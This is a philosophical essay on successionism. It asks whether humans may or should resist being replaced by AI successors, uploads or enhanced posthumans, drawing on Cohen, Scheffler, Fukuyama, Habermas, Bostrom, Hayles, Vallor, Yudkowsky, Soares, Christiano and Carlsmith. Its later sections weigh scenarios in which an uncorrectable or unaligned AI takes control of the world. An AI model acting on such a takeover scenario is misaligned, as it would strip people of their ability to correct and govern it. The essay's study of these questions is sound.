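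Her analogy supports only a permission to resist, and she doesn't really claim more than that. She says it would be odd to tell other people to prefer her family to theirs. She expects them to agree only that everyone should be allowed to prefer their own, and that the species should continue. Real families also create obligations, since a father who gave his daughter's place at the table to a more talented child would be failing her. But he owes her this because he is her father and they share a life, and most humans have no such relationship with one another. The post *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* doesn't separate permission from obligation carefully enough when it says that you are "allowed – even obligated" to protect yourself, and that you may have goals without justifying them. If a goal needs no justification, it is hard to see why someone without it would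 be obliged to adopt it.

### Cohen on keeping what exists

In "Rescuing Conservatism", published in 2011, two years after his death, the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something somewhat better. Suppose that a museum could melt down a good bronze statue and use the metal to cast a slightly finer one. Someone who thought only about the amount of beauty in the world would do it. In Cohen's view, that person would be failing to value the statue itself and treating it as a mere container for beauty, which a better container could replace.

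He distinguished this from personal attachment. He had used the same pencil eraser for 46 years, and although it had worn from a block into a rough ball, he would not have wanted a new one. He did not expect anyone else to care about it, whereas anyone who understands sculpture has a reason to want to keep the statue.

Humanity could be valuable in both ways. We are attached to it because it is ours, but an impartial observer could also value it for producing music, mathematics and a great deal of kindness. Unlike Panickssery's defence, Cohen's does not depend on belonging to the group, so a wise AI with no loyalty to our species would still have a reason to keep humanity. Cohen's defence also applies to Shiller's peaceful version of replacement, because something valuable would be lost unnecessarily even if nobody alive were worse off.

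Cohen allowed that a replacement could be so much better than an existing valuable thing that we should accept it, and this is a problem when the numbers are large. If a bias towards existing things simply multiplies their value, it would have to multiply it by more than 15 to favour the 10 humans over the 100 happier digital minds in the earlier example. Engineers could overcome even that by making the digital minds happier still. But people do not usually value things this way. Someone who would not exchange an old friend for a more amusing one would also refuse to exchange that friend for 16 such people.

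Cohen's view therefore comes nearer than the others to requiring resistance. Anyone who sees what is valuable in humanity has a reason to keep it, and giving it up for a modest improvement would be a mistake. But a large enough gain could outweigh that reason, and Cohen gave no rule for how large. He also refused to use it to defend injustice, such as preserving a valuable old way of life that depended on slaves. This would matter if the future of humanity came to depend on conscious AIs that were forced to work.

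### Scheffler on the people who come after us

Samuel Scheffler approaches the question by considering how the end of humanity would affect people still alive. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He then takes a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone becomes infertile. Nobody in this case dies early, but no more people are born.

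Scheffler thinks that most of us would be deeply distressed in both cases, and that many of our activities would start to seem pointless. A scientist might stop looking for a cancer treatment that would take 50 years to develop. People might also lose the motivation for things they could still do, such as writing novels or studying history. If this is right, we depend on future people for much of the value of our own lives. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the survival of people we'll never meet matters more to us than our own, since we all expect to die and still manage to live full lives.

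*Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018) argues that our concern for future generations comes largely from attachment. We love humanity, and we value things such as languages, sciences and traditions. Valuing something partly means wanting it to last. We therefore have reasons to care about the future that don't come from a duty to maximise happiness, and more happiness elsewhere doesn't cancel them.

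AI successors are a harder case than the asteroid, because some work could continue. A mathematician might be content for machines to take over her problems. A man who has spent 40 years keeping a village festival going would probably not feel the same about robots dancing in an empty village. The successors' attitude to what came before also matters. If they continued our sciences and told our stories because they cared about them, the distress Scheffler describes might largely disappear. Danaher hopes for this from artificial offspring.

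Scheffler's argument shows that people's wish for humanity to continue is bound up with nearly everything else they value, so it would be unreasonable to ask them to drop it as if it were merely a matter of taste. This permits them to resist humanity's replacement, and gives those who love humanity a reason to do so. But it would give no such reason to someone who cared only about mathematics and was confident that AIs would carry it on.

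### Whether a racist could say the same

A white supremacist can make all of these arguments. He can say that he makes no claim about the universe and that white people are simply more important to him. He can call his preference innate and compare his race to a family. He can describe his town before integration as something valuable that he wants to keep, and he can say that his life would lose its meaning if his race died out. If these are bad reasons when he gives them, why would they be good ones when the group is humanity? Singer makes this objection, saying that people have always justified ignoring others' interests by naming a group and pointing out that the others do not belong to it.

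Williams replied that racism works differently. He thought few racists have been satisfied with "because he's white" as a reason. When challenged, they made false claims about the intelligence or character of black people. People who put humans first seem to need no reason beyond "It's a human being." The chimpanzee experiment supports Williams, since most people helped the human without believing that the human had the better mind. But it supports Singer just as much, because a racist who admitted he had no other reason would still be a racist, and a preference with no further reason behind it is what Singer means by prejudice.

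Williams's remark about animals doesn't help here either. Even if it distinguishes racism from the way we treat pigs, an AI that could ask for a justification would, in that respect, be like the people whom racists mistreat.

A better reply is that we don't object to every preference for one's own group, only to those people use to take things from others or to treat their suffering as unimportant. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill us and take the Earth. The aliens are more advanced than we are and have hopes and dreams of their own, but he expects that even Page would support the humans. He also thinks it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people.

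| What someone wants for their own group | Between human groups | Between humans and AIs |
|---|---|---|
| To go on existing | A small nation that hopes its language and people will last | Humans who hope that humanity will last |
| To rescue its members first | A father who saves his own child from a fire | A rescuer who saves a person before a conscious AI |
| To take what others have | Colonists who seize land | Humans who make conscious AIs work under compulsion |
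| To ignore what others suffer | Slave owners | Owners who do not care whether their AIs are in pain |
| To stop members from leaving | Laws against marrying outside the group | Laws against uploading |

The first row seems innocent in both columns, and the third and fourth seem wrong in both. The parallel with racism is therefore sound, but it doesn't show that it's wrong to want humanity to continue. That wish becomes objectionable when someone uses it to justify anything in the lower rows.

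The second row is more difficult. Most people admire a father who saves his own child first, but would think badly of a firefighter who saved white children first. Someone who saved a human before an equally conscious AI could resemble either of them. If the rescuer chose the human only because the human was made of flesh, the choice would be hard to distinguish from the firefighter's. It would be harder still if the AI were an upload who had been the rescuer's neighbour for 30 years. But an AI with backups would be in less danger, and choosing the human for that reason would not be partial.

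Alexander himself argues that if the aliens want to kill us, we may defend ourselves because everyone has a right to life, whatever their species. This argument is not speciesist, because it would equally protect peaceful AIs from violent humans. But it covers only replacement by force. If humanity dwindled while machines took over, nobody would have violated anyone's right to life, and people who objected would need Cohen's or Scheffler's arguments instead.

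The view in the last row limits what opponents of replacement can do to other humans. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone 2013) notes that people who favour genetic enhancement tend to think species membership is morally irrelevant. Someone who thinks it matters may refuse to enhance their own children, but would need a further argument to justify stopping a neighbour from enhancing theirs. Similarly, wanting one's people to last does not justify forbidding one's daughter to marry a foreigner.

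### Conscious AIs that already exist

If a conscious AI already exists, people who prefer humans can no longer say that their preference affects only imaginary beings. Partiality can justify giving humans priority, but it can't justify ignoring everyone else's interests. A parent may pay for her own child's education and not for a stranger's, but she may not steal from the stranger or hurt him. Similarly, someone who counts a human interest as ten times as important as an AI's similar interest would still have to admit that severe pain in the AI outweighs a small convenience for a person.

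People on both sides of the dispute accept that AIs could deserve moral consideration. Singer thinks it quite likely that we will create a conscious being at some point. In a talk listed in Metacast's *Peter Singer* (2025), he says that if it resembled an animal, we ought to treat it much better than we treat animals now. AI Frontiers presents its essay as an attack on impartiality between species and recommends Hendrycks's theory instead, but the essay also says that humanity could give AIs moral consideration where appropriate.

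That theory may not protect AIs very well, because they are easy to copy, and copies have to share the concern for their common pattern. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects that if enormous numbers of copies of a man called John were already suffering, the theory would imply that creating 100 quadrillion more was hardly bad at all. This looks like a serious fault, because each new John would be in as much pain as the first. Dividing up concern is a bad way to decide whose pain to stop, though it may be a reasonable way to decide whose company or culture to preserve.

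Cohen's argument would also apply to conscious AIs once they existed. If they had friendships, projects and a culture of their own, they too would be existing valuable things, and humans would have a reason not to delete them to make something slightly better. Even people who had rightly opposed creating them would have this reason.

The comparison with racism is most useful as a warning that people may believe what is profitable to believe. Slave owners told themselves that their slaves felt less than they did, which helped them justify profiting from slavery. A company whose AIs did most of its work would have a similar motive to deny that they felt anything. The denial might be true, but the company's preference for humans would not be evidence for it.

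## Whether there is a human nature to preserve

People can prefer humanity, as Bernard Williams did, without believing that humans are special. Bioconservatives, who oppose using technology to change human nature, make the stronger claim that humans share something essential, which enhancement or uploading would damage or destroy. If they are right, someone could survive every step of becoming posthuman and still lose what made their life human.

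In *How transhumanism dangerously ignores human nature*, Edwards describes a festival debate at which the transhumanist Zoltan Istvan called death "a technical problem" and asked who in the audience had lost someone they loved. The neuroscientist Àlex Gómez-Marín answered that transhumanism was a "death cult" that wanted to extinguish the human condition. Susan Schneider, who had been a transhumanist at eighteen, only repeated her objection that an upload would be a copy. Good evidence that people survive uploading would answer Schneider's objection but not Gómez-Marín's. However, he needs to explain what the human condition is and which parts of it are worth keeping, since it has also included dying of diseases such as malaria.

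The bioethicist Leon Kass thought that each kind of creature has a given nature, and that we should respect ours as a gift. He thought turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, and suspected that turning him into more than a man might do the same. He predicted that once people had full technical control of their nature, they would use it to make themselves comfortable and would end up without longings, like "a contented cow".

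### Fukuyama on equal rights

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama gave the objection a political form in his book *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). Two years later *Foreign Policy* asked him to contribute to an issue on the world's most dangerous ideas, and Fukuyama chose transhumanism. His argument runs as follows:

1. The American founders wrote that all men are created equal but left out women and black people. Societies slowly came to accept that simply being human entitles a person to equal rights.
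2. People accept this because they believe that all humans share an essence that matters far more than differences in colour, beauty or intelligence.
3. Transhumanists want to modify that essence.
4. If some people become superior in this way, they may claim greater rights than those left behind.
5. So enhancement threatens equality, and with it liberal democracy.

In the book he calls the essence Factor X, meaning what remains of a person after we take away everything accidental, such as looks, class and talents. It includes reason, language, moral choice, emotion and consciousness, and he thinks what matters is how they combine in a human being.

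Step 4 does not follow from the other steps. The political philosopher John Rawls compared the basis of equality to being inside a circle, where some points are nearer the centre but all are equally inside. If people have equal rights because they can understand and act on moral reasons, then someone who does this brilliantly has the same rights as someone who barely manages it. Democracies already work this way when they give a chess grandmaster one vote, the same as any other voter.

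Some of Fukuyama's later remarks make his position harder to defend. In *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, the podcaster Joseph Walker asked him whether Neanderthals would have had rights. Fukuyama answered that we should protect them from suffering, but that a people whose minds never developed past the age of seven should probably not vote. He also said that dogs seem to have several parts of Factor X. So he accepts that a being can have only some parts of Factor X and be owed only some rights. A posthuman could use the same reasoning about us, treating us as the people whose minds never developed past the age of seven.

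Rawls's circle offers some protection here. We deny small children the vote because they can't understand the choice, not because cleverer adults exist. But if posthumans ran an economy and a legal system that no ordinary human could follow, ordinary humans might not understand what they were voting on, and they would then fall outside the circle even though they hadn't changed.

Fukuyama is more convincing when he predicts what people will come to believe. He told Walker that medieval aristocrats were taller and better developed than peasants because they ate better, and that these visible differences reinforced the belief that the two classes deserved different political standing. If rich families could buy such advantages genetically, he would expect similar demands for different classes of rights. That seems quite likely, but it is as good a reason to give everybody access to enhancement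 as to ban it, though Fukuyama doubts that people in the poorest countries would get access.

He also asks whether people could really choose not to enhance themselves once others had done so. If a treatment gave half the children in a school much better memories than the rest, few parents would feel free to refuse it for their own child, even if they disliked it and the law left the choice to them.

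He also argues that our good and bad traits depend on one another, so that without aggression we could not defend ourselves and without jealousy we would never love. Anyone who changes one trait will therefore change others without knowing which. This is a sensible warning to someone editing a genome, but his examples overstate the connection. People who are much less jealous than others generally still seem able to love.

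Fukuyama's best point may be about obedience. Governments have tried to make people compliant with labour camps, propaganda and re-education, and in his view they eventually failed because human nature resisted. He fears that genetic engineering or drugs might succeed. This argument depends only on the fact that people are hard to remould and that this has protected them, not on a mysterious Factor X. Uploads would lose much of that protection. Changing a prisoner's convictions takes a government years and often fails, but whoever runs an upload's computer might be able to change its convictions by editing a file.

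### Habermas on being the author of one's own life

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried more about who decides what humans are like than about the result. In *The Future of Human Nature*, published in English in 2003, he argued that free people need to be able to think of themselves as authors of their own lives and as everyone else's equals. He thought parents who design a child's genes endanger both.

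Suppose one couple sends their daughter to piano lessons at six, while another chooses genes to give theirs a talent for music. At fifteen, the first girl can tell her parents that the lessons were their dream, not hers, and quit. The second girl can quit too, but she can't reject the genes her parents chose, and whenever she notices her talent, she may feel that somebody else's plan is at work in her. Her relationship with her parents will also stay unequal even after she grows up, because they designed her and she can never do the same to them.

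Habermas accepted edits that prevent a terrible disease, since we can reasonably presume that the child would agree to them, but he objected to edits meant to make her musical because we can't presume the same there.

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) replies that a girl whose parents chose her genes has as much choice about her life as one who got her genes by chance. She may have more, because health, intelligence and self-control open more paths than they close. If she disliked the result, the technology to reverse it would probably exist in her time.

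These are good points about how many options she has, but Habermas was talking about her relations with other people. Unlike chance, parents have hopes for her and can be disappointed in her. Bostrom's other example is harder for Habermas. Suppose that playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children more musical. Nobody would want to ban it, although it too would be a one-sided decision by the parents, made before the child could object. Habermas could say that the effect would be small, or he could accept the implication and disapprove of the concerts.

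Bostrom adds that people once wrongly predicted that children conceived by in vitro fertilisation would suffer psychological damage. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, since ordinary fertility treatment of that period did not let parents choose their children's talents. There is hardly any evidence about designed children. Walker mentions three babies with edited genomes, all born in China, and the oldest are only about eight.

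An adult who decides to be uploaded makes that choice herself, so Habermas's objection doesn't apply to her. It applies much more to AIs built from scratch, if they ever have lives of their own. Engineers who align an AI choose its aims and character far more thoroughly than any parent could choose a child's. They can't avoid shaping it, because any training gives an AI some character, even if nobody intended it. Anyone who applied Habermas's view to such AIs would have to want them built so that they could later question what their makers had given them, as the girl with the piano lessons could.

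### Dignity as a gift

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. Catholics have a reason to resist transhumanism that does not depend on predictions about democracy or family life. The teaching Leo inherited is that God created human beings in his own image, so each person has a dignity that no ability can increase and no illness or crime can take away. *Dignitas Infinita*, a 2024 declaration by the Vatican's doctrinal office under Pope Francis, calls this ontological dignity and distinguishes it from the moral dignity that people can lose by behaving badly.

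The same tradition holds that a person is a unity of body and soul. A Catholic can therefore object that a transhumanist treats the body as equipment, and that a computer holding the pattern of someone's brain would not be that person. A Catholic can also object to the motive for becoming posthuman. If a frail old woman is worth as much as an Olympic athlete, nobody becomes worth more by becoming posthuman, and people who think otherwise may start to look down on those who stay frail.

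This teaching implies that enhancement cannot destroy human dignity, because nothing can. A child with edited genes would have full dignity, as the Church holds that a child conceived by in vitro fertilisation does, even though it condemns the method. So Catholics can affirm that edited and unedited children have the equality that Fukuyama feared they would lose. Even if Catholics think the parents or engineers did wrong, they must regard the child as fully human.

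People who do not believe in God have no reason to accept the first step. Many of them still believe that human worth does not depend on ability, and they may find this surprisingly hard to justify without that step.

### Bostrom on posthuman dignity

Bostrom thinks the dispute suffers from an unclear use of the word "dignity". It can mean moral status, especially the right to a basic level of respect, or excellence, as when we say someone faced ruin with dignity. He argues that posthumans could have both. They could be owed as much respect as we are, and they might be more honest, brave or kind than any of us.

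He thinks Fukuyama assumes that moral respect is in fixed supply, so that giving some to posthumans would leave less for infants, disabled people or the unenhanced. He answers that Western societies extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to people who were not white without taking it from anyone else. He is right about status, but those groups had less power than the people they were asking to treat them as equals, and posthumans might have more.

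Bostrom argues, against Kass, that nature is no guide to what is good. Cancer, malaria and dementia are natural, and murder, torture and racism come from human nature. He also denies that Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which Kass cites, shows what enhancement leads to. The people in the novel are less than human, he argues, because they live to a normal age and the government has deliberately stunted most of their minds. Bostrom wants individuals to choose for themselves so that no government can do this.

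Kass has no good answer to the objection that human nature includes a great deal of cruelty, but Fukuyama may not need one. He can accept the objection and still say that it is useful for everyone to have roughly the same nature. Bostrom's appeal to freedom of choice doesn't help parents who feel they have to enhance their children.

Bostrom's comparison with our ancestors is more persuasive. We read, fly and expect to see our grandchildren grow up. A hunter-gatherer might well think us posthuman already, yet we don't think we have lost our dignity. But most of those changes were to tools and institutions. A hunter-gatherer's baby brought up in Paris today would probably fit in, which suggests that the nature Fukuyama wants to keep has hardly changed.

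Bostrom also replies to the fear that posthumans and ordinary humans would go to war, which had led the lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi to propose treating heritable genetic changes as a crime against humanity. Bostrom points out that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could already gang up and kill the shortest tenth, and that laws and institutions prevent this. He expects a continuum of modified people that overlaps with the unmodified, rather than a clean split into two species.

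This is plausible for genetic enhancement, where altered and unaltered people would be relatives and colleagues, but much less so for superintelligent machines, since there may be nobody in between them and humans. Bostrom treats that case separately, saying that anyone who makes a being capable of taking over the planet must ensure that it has humane inclinations, and should have to show that launching it is safer than the alternative.

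The accounts of dignity give different answers about different posthumans:

| Where dignity comes from | Child with edited genes | Upload | AI built from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukuyama's Factor X | Uncertain, if the edits alter how human traits combine | Only if it really feels and has human emotions | Only if it really feels and has much of the rest of Factor X |
| Creation in God's image | Yes | No, if a copied pattern has no soul | No |
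| What a being is and can become (Bostrom) | Yes | Yes, if it has a mind like ours | Yes, if it has a mind like ours |

Bostrom rejects pedigree as a basis for dignity, so his account is the most inclusive in the table and the only one on which a good enough AI successor would have everything that gives us our standing. He doesn't conclude that such a successor should replace us, and equal standing wouldn't be a reason for it to do so.

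### How information lost its body

Fukuyama and Bostrom disagree about whether to improve humans, but both assume that we know roughly what a human is. Critical posthumanists reject this assumption. N. Katherine Hayles, a founder of the school, begins *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with Moravec's story of the robot surgeon. The story struck her as a nightmare, and she wanted to know how an intelligent man could come to believe that a mind could leave its body.

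Her answer is partly a history of the word "information". In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon defined the amount of information in a source of messages by how unpredictable the messages are:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the probability of each possible message, and the sum covers all of them. A fair coin toss gives one bit, and a choice among eight equally likely messages gives three. The number of bits is the same whether the coin decides a household chore or a war, and whether the result arrives by letter or by telephone. Shannon deliberately left out meaning and physical medium, because a telephone company has to carry every call, whatever it is about.

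The British physicist Donald MacKay proposed a different definition, based on the change a message makes in the person who receives it. It was closer to what people ordinarily mean, but hardly anyone could measure it, and Shannon's version won. Hayles argues that scientists in the new field of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, then extended Shannon's idea from telephones to living beings. In her account, they began to think of a person as a pattern that happened to be in a body. Herbrechter notes that her title is in the past tense because she thinks the wish behind transhumanism was already present when cybernetics began.

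She objects that leaving the body out of a measurement doesn't show that anything can exist without a body. Every message has had a physical form, such as ink, sound or electric current. A human mind also develops with hunger, balance, hormones and hands, and uses them when it thinks. Whoever reads out the pattern of a brain has to decide what belongs to the pattern and what merely carries it. Moravec called everything except the pattern jelly, a decision he had made before the operation started.

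Moravec could accept much of this. He thought an upload would still need something physical to run on, and he gave the patient a robot body. His argument requires only that the same mind could run in different material, and if the glands and the gut turn out to matter, technicians could try to simulate those too. Hayles therefore shows that Shannon's theory doesn't support uploading, not that uploading is impossible. The language of "patterns" and "information" can make it sound as if science had already settled the matter.

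Her other criticism is that the upload, which transhumanists present as something new, relies on a very old idea of the self. Liberal philosophers had long described a free person as the owner of himself, who has a body much as he has a house. On her reading, uploading takes this humanist idea to its limit, because the person leaves behind his body, the last inconvenience, and keeps everything he cares about.

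Critical posthumanists reject both Moravec and Kass because both believe in a core that makes us what we are. Kass wants to keep that core in the body nature gave it, while Moravec wants to free it from the body. Herbrechter holds that humans became what they are through their entanglement with animals, tools and other people, so there was never a pure human nature for technology to spoil.

In *Sarah Bakewell on Posthumanism, Transhumanism, and What it Actually Means to Be*, Bakewell accuses posthumanists of anti-humanism. She means people who look forward to a world with few or no humans, such as the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which the environmentalist Les Knight founded in 1991. She sees an old-fashioned sense of sin in them. The charge fits that movement fairly well, but not Herbrechter, who wants humans to stay and use their power for as many of the planet's inhabitants as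 possible.

But his position requires humans to be unusual in at least one way, because nobody would give that responsibility to wolves or wheat. He can consistently say that a greater ability to decide does not make humans worth more, but this concedes to humanists that human agency matters and cannot be only a story that powerful people told about themselves.

Herbrechter also thinks that technology leaders promote downloading minds because they are making the world unliveable for minds with bodies. He gives no evidence that this is their motive, and the simpler explanation is that they do not want to die. He is more helpful when he admits that the theorists on his own side who celebrated cyborgs and mixed identities in the 1980s and 1990s were naive, since companies were happy to sell people as many new identities as they could afford.

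If humans have always been changing, it is hard to see why this school should object to one change more than another. Its members can criticise uploading as a fantasy of escape, or because the machines would use energy that other living things need, but not as a violation of human nature. They offer little clear guidance to someone who understands all this and still wants to be uploaded.

### A humanism without a fixed essence

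Herbrechter distrusts calls for a "new humanism", which he thinks have helped technology companies do as they please. Sigal Samuel makes such a call in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), whose subtitle says that we need a new humanism before the AI successionists win. She and the philosopher Shannon Vallor want to defend human beings without first finding a Factor X.

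In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor adopts the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that humans have no ready-made nature and must keep making themselves, so change in itself is no threat to us. She wants to protect the way of life from which morality comes. Humans are born helpless, get ill, grieve, and need one another throughout their lives, and she thinks ideas such as care, fairness and courage make sense because of this. She rejects the view that morality is a set of correct answers that a more powerful computer could look up.

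Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects to the word "superhuman". She asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy, self-reflection or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. Her claim that the most ordinary human "does vastly more" than the most powerful AI system looks dated as a comparison of abilities, but her question to Bengio does not depend on it, because a machine to which nothing matters would surpass us only at tasks, even if it beat us at every one.

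Samuel takes the pluralist approach behind her advice column at Vox. Value pluralism is the view that people have many equally valid values, which often conflict and cannot all be converted into a single score. A pluralist can hold that there are many good ways to live a human life, and that ranking them all on one scale, whether of intelligence, happiness or potentia, leaves something out, without having to say what a human essentially is. Pluralism also gives Samuel a reason to oppose replacement, the same one the woman had for refusing to swap her forest for one that scored higher.

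Torres complains that Samuel's criticism is too narrow, because a humanism directed only against the successionists would not address transhumanists who want transformed versions of themselves to displace our species.

A single case shows the differences. Ines is 70, healthy, and wants to be uploaded. Her society permits uploading, and about a third of the population has already done it. The others still have working hospitals, schools and farms, and a full share in government. Her brother Tomás intends to grow old in the usual way. We can set aside the question of survival by assuming that the upload would be conscious and would be Ines.

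Vallor's account doesn't necessarily count against Ines, even though she wants to escape the weaknesses that, in Vallor's view, make people moral. An upload is still vulnerable because it depends on electricity, on the people who maintain the machines, and on laws that stop anyone from copying or editing it. If Ines goes on ringing Tomás every evening, quarrels with him about their mother's house and sits up with him when he is dying, she is still living among people who need her and whom she needs. If she speeds herself up a thousandfold and retires to a private world with nobody else in it, she has left that way of life, just as she would have by moving to a hermitage. Whether she passes Vallor's test therefore depends on how she lives after uploading, not on what she is made of.

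Istvan would object that vulnerability is nothing to be proud of. If people invented morality to cope with hunger and disease, ending hunger and disease would be a triumph for morality. Vallor can accept this for particular evils, but she has to hold that some dependence on one another is worth keeping even when technology could remove it. Most people who have loved someone would probably agree. But this is a judgement about what is good in human life, and an upload who had stopped needing anyone might sincerely reject it.

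A pluralist would find the choice itself easier. Ines gains time and safety and gives up her body, the taste of bread and the company of people who are ageing with her. No formula can show that her gains outweigh her losses, or that Tomás is making a mistake. Each can find the other's choice sad and still respect it, as believers and atheists in the same family often do. A bioconservative who wanted to stop Ines would have to do more than show that she was leaving human nature behind.

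It is harder for a pluralist to say what "room" for Tomás requires. Suppose that after thirty years the uploads, who never sleep and think faster, own most of the land and do most of the skilled work. Nobody has forced Tomás to do anything, but his doctor has uploaded, the school in his village has closed, and his granddaughter believes she must upload to have any career. This raises Fukuyama's question about who can realistically refuse to follow. A pluralist who answered that the law still allowed her to refuse would be protecting very little real variety. To keep both ways of living as real options, society would have to limit what the uploads may own or do, and Ines might reasonably complain that it was restricting her because of how she had chosen to live.

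## Whether a future with aligned AI would still replace humanity

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Émile Torres both want companies to stop trying to build superintelligence. Suppose the companies build it anyway and, as they hope, it is aligned and kills nobody. It cures diseases, then offers people new bodies, digital minds and the energy of other stars. Yudkowsky calls this kind of outcome a "glorious transhumanist future" (quoted in Torres 2026, *AI Safety, Explained*), but Torres thinks it would end our species.

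People who want to protect a future civilisation of digital minds and people who want to prevent one can both warn about an AI that kills everyone, because that would be terrible on almost any view. Some people object only to the killing. People with what Torres calls a "further-loss view" also mourn the lost future, which many early advocates of AI safety hoped would be a civilisation of digital minds.

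### How much of our values an AI would need

After changing his mind about superintelligence, Yudkowsky believed that a machine could be brilliant and still have worthless goals. In *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) he argues that nearly all possible goals are worthless by human standards. He thinks the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless whatever steers it has reliably inherited the details of human morals and of what he calls metamorals, the standards by which people criticise and improve their morals.

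He holds that human values are complex, because people care about many things that no short rule covers. He also holds that they are fragile, meaning that losing a single part can destroy nearly all the value of the future. He imagines three AIs that have almost everything right:

- One shares all our values except our dislike of repetition. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.
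- Another wants the feelings we enjoy but does not care what they are about. It feels that it has made a great discovery or found the perfect lover, and has done neither.
- The last makes real discoveries but does not care whether anybody experiences them, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he does not know whether this one is possible.

Arithmetic can illustrate what Yudkowsky means by fragile. Suppose a good future has four ingredients, each scoring 10 out of 10. If we add the scores, the total is 40, and losing one ingredient reduces it to 30. If we multiply them, the product is 10,000, and losing one ingredient reduces it to zero. He thinks some human values, though not all, work like the multiplied scores.

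Yudkowsky concludes that the human wish for constant novelty is a peculiarity of how we evolved, and that most possible minds would lack it. Suppose an AI has 10,000 dinners to eat and wants only to enjoy each as much as possible. It might try 100 restaurants and then go to the best one 9,900 times. A person would be sick of that restaurant within a month, but the AI has already found a good option, and trying more would mean giving up good dinners.

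One commenter on the essay objected that human values may be just the details of some simpler aim. The chess computer Deep Blue judged positions with a formula of about 8,000 parts, but someone who lost the formula could write another that played as well, knowing only that the aim was to win. Another commenter answered that if Deep Blue had loved those 8,000 parts for their own sake, losing them would have been a disaster for it, however many games its replacement won. This answer seems right, because people do not love their friends as a means to some simpler evolutionary aim.

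A better objection is that values are fragile only if we have to get them right all at once. Someone taking down a twelve-digit telephone number is less likely to make a mistake if they write each digit as they hear it, and can ask the speaker to repeat one, than if they try to memorise the whole number first. If AIs improve slowly and people can keep correcting them, a missing value need not be fatal. Yudkowsky's conclusion is strongest if one AI quickly gains so much power that nobody can correct it.

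His argument also looks different given what present AIs can do. A chatbot trained on human writing can explain why endless repetition would be dreadful, so the information about our values is not hard to supply, but making an AI care about those values is still an unsolved problem.

### Which strange minds to welcome

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks accusations of speciesism like Larry Page's miss the point. In *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free* (Soares, 2023), he writes that he would welcome a future full of weird artificial minds having fun in ways he could hardly understand. He expects AI to lead to a bleak future because he doubts that future will contain any fun.

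Soares separates narrow desires, such as his own liking for vanilla ice cream, from broad ones, such as the wish that everyone should have ice cream they enjoy and that aliens should get whatever satisfies aliens. He wants AIs to share the broad desires and doesn't mind whether they share his taste for vanilla. But the broad desires are still human. We might think fondly of an intelligent ant queen and hope she gets what she wants, but that would not make her think fondly of us. Soares concludes that an AI will care about minds unlike its own only if somebody works out how to make it care.

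This is a good reply to Page. Even if we should welcome any mind whose life is worthwhile, it doesn't follow that we should welcome a particular AI unless it has such a life or will make room for others that do. It is a weaker reply to Shiller and Faggella, who already say that a successor must meet certain conditions. They and Soares disagree mostly about how hard it is to meet those conditions.

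*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that many people think it very hard because they picture an unaligned AI as a machine that makes paperclips. Its evidence, a Twitter poll, is weak, but the suspicion is reasonable. Engineers train real AIs on human writing and select them for being useful to people, so they may have goals that are neither ours nor random.

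The AI researcher Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs would be good successors to humanity. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If a future with aligned AI scores 100 and extinction scores 0, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must score at least 90. Christiano guessed that unaligned AIs would average about 25 on this scale, but said that more thought might move his estimate to 0 or above 90. If the guess is right, the average unaligned AI would fall far short, though some might still qualify.

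Like Moravec, many people compare AIs to children, but Christiano thinks it would be just as accurate to compare them to companies. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the galaxy in pursuit of profit, or of some quantity once related to profit, and it is far from obvious that we should be happy about that. He also argues that if an AI is conscious, we should not mistreat it, but that doesn't make it fit to decide what happens to everything else. Confusing the two could become dangerous if companies built AIs to seem lovable, because anyone who refused to hand the universe to one would look heartless.

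Christiano's best candidates for good successors are creatures that evolve in a computer simulation, form a civilisation and then receive control of the real world. If they came from the same kind of process that produced us, he sees little reason to think they would be worse than us, and he thinks the golden rule applies to them as it would to aliens. Nobody is likely to build AI this way, but the example shows that an AI could be unaligned, in the sense that nobody gave it our goals, and still be a decent successor. Christiano would still much prefer an aligned AI, because people could then keep thinking before making any irreversible choice.

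*An even deeper atheism* (2024), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, discusses the economist Robin Hanson's charge that people who worry about AI treat it as an alien "other" and want too much control over the values that steer the future. Carlsmith finds parts of the charge implausible, but he thinks it points to a real discomfort with wanting so much control, and that the fragility of value makes this discomfort worse.

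If a small difference in values can ruin the future, small differences between people's values are a concern too. Scott Alexander compared moral theories to railway lines that share a track through the city centre and then separate. A Catholic and a utilitarian agree that it is good to feed a hungry child, but if each could rearrange a galaxy, one might fill it with worship and the other with pleasure, and each might find the other's galaxy nearly worthless. Yudkowsky hopes that people would agree much more if they knew more and thought for longer. If he is wrong, an AI aligned with one person or company could be almost as bad for everyone else as an unaligned one.

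People who disagree this deeply already live alongside each other, partly because none of them has the power to remake the world. Carlsmith therefore looks to traditions of tolerance that tell people how to treat others whose values differ, as well as what to do with spare matter and energy. He observes that a machine turning the universe into paperclips looks rather like a total utilitarian turning it into happiness, because in both cases one agent takes everything and uses it for one purpose.

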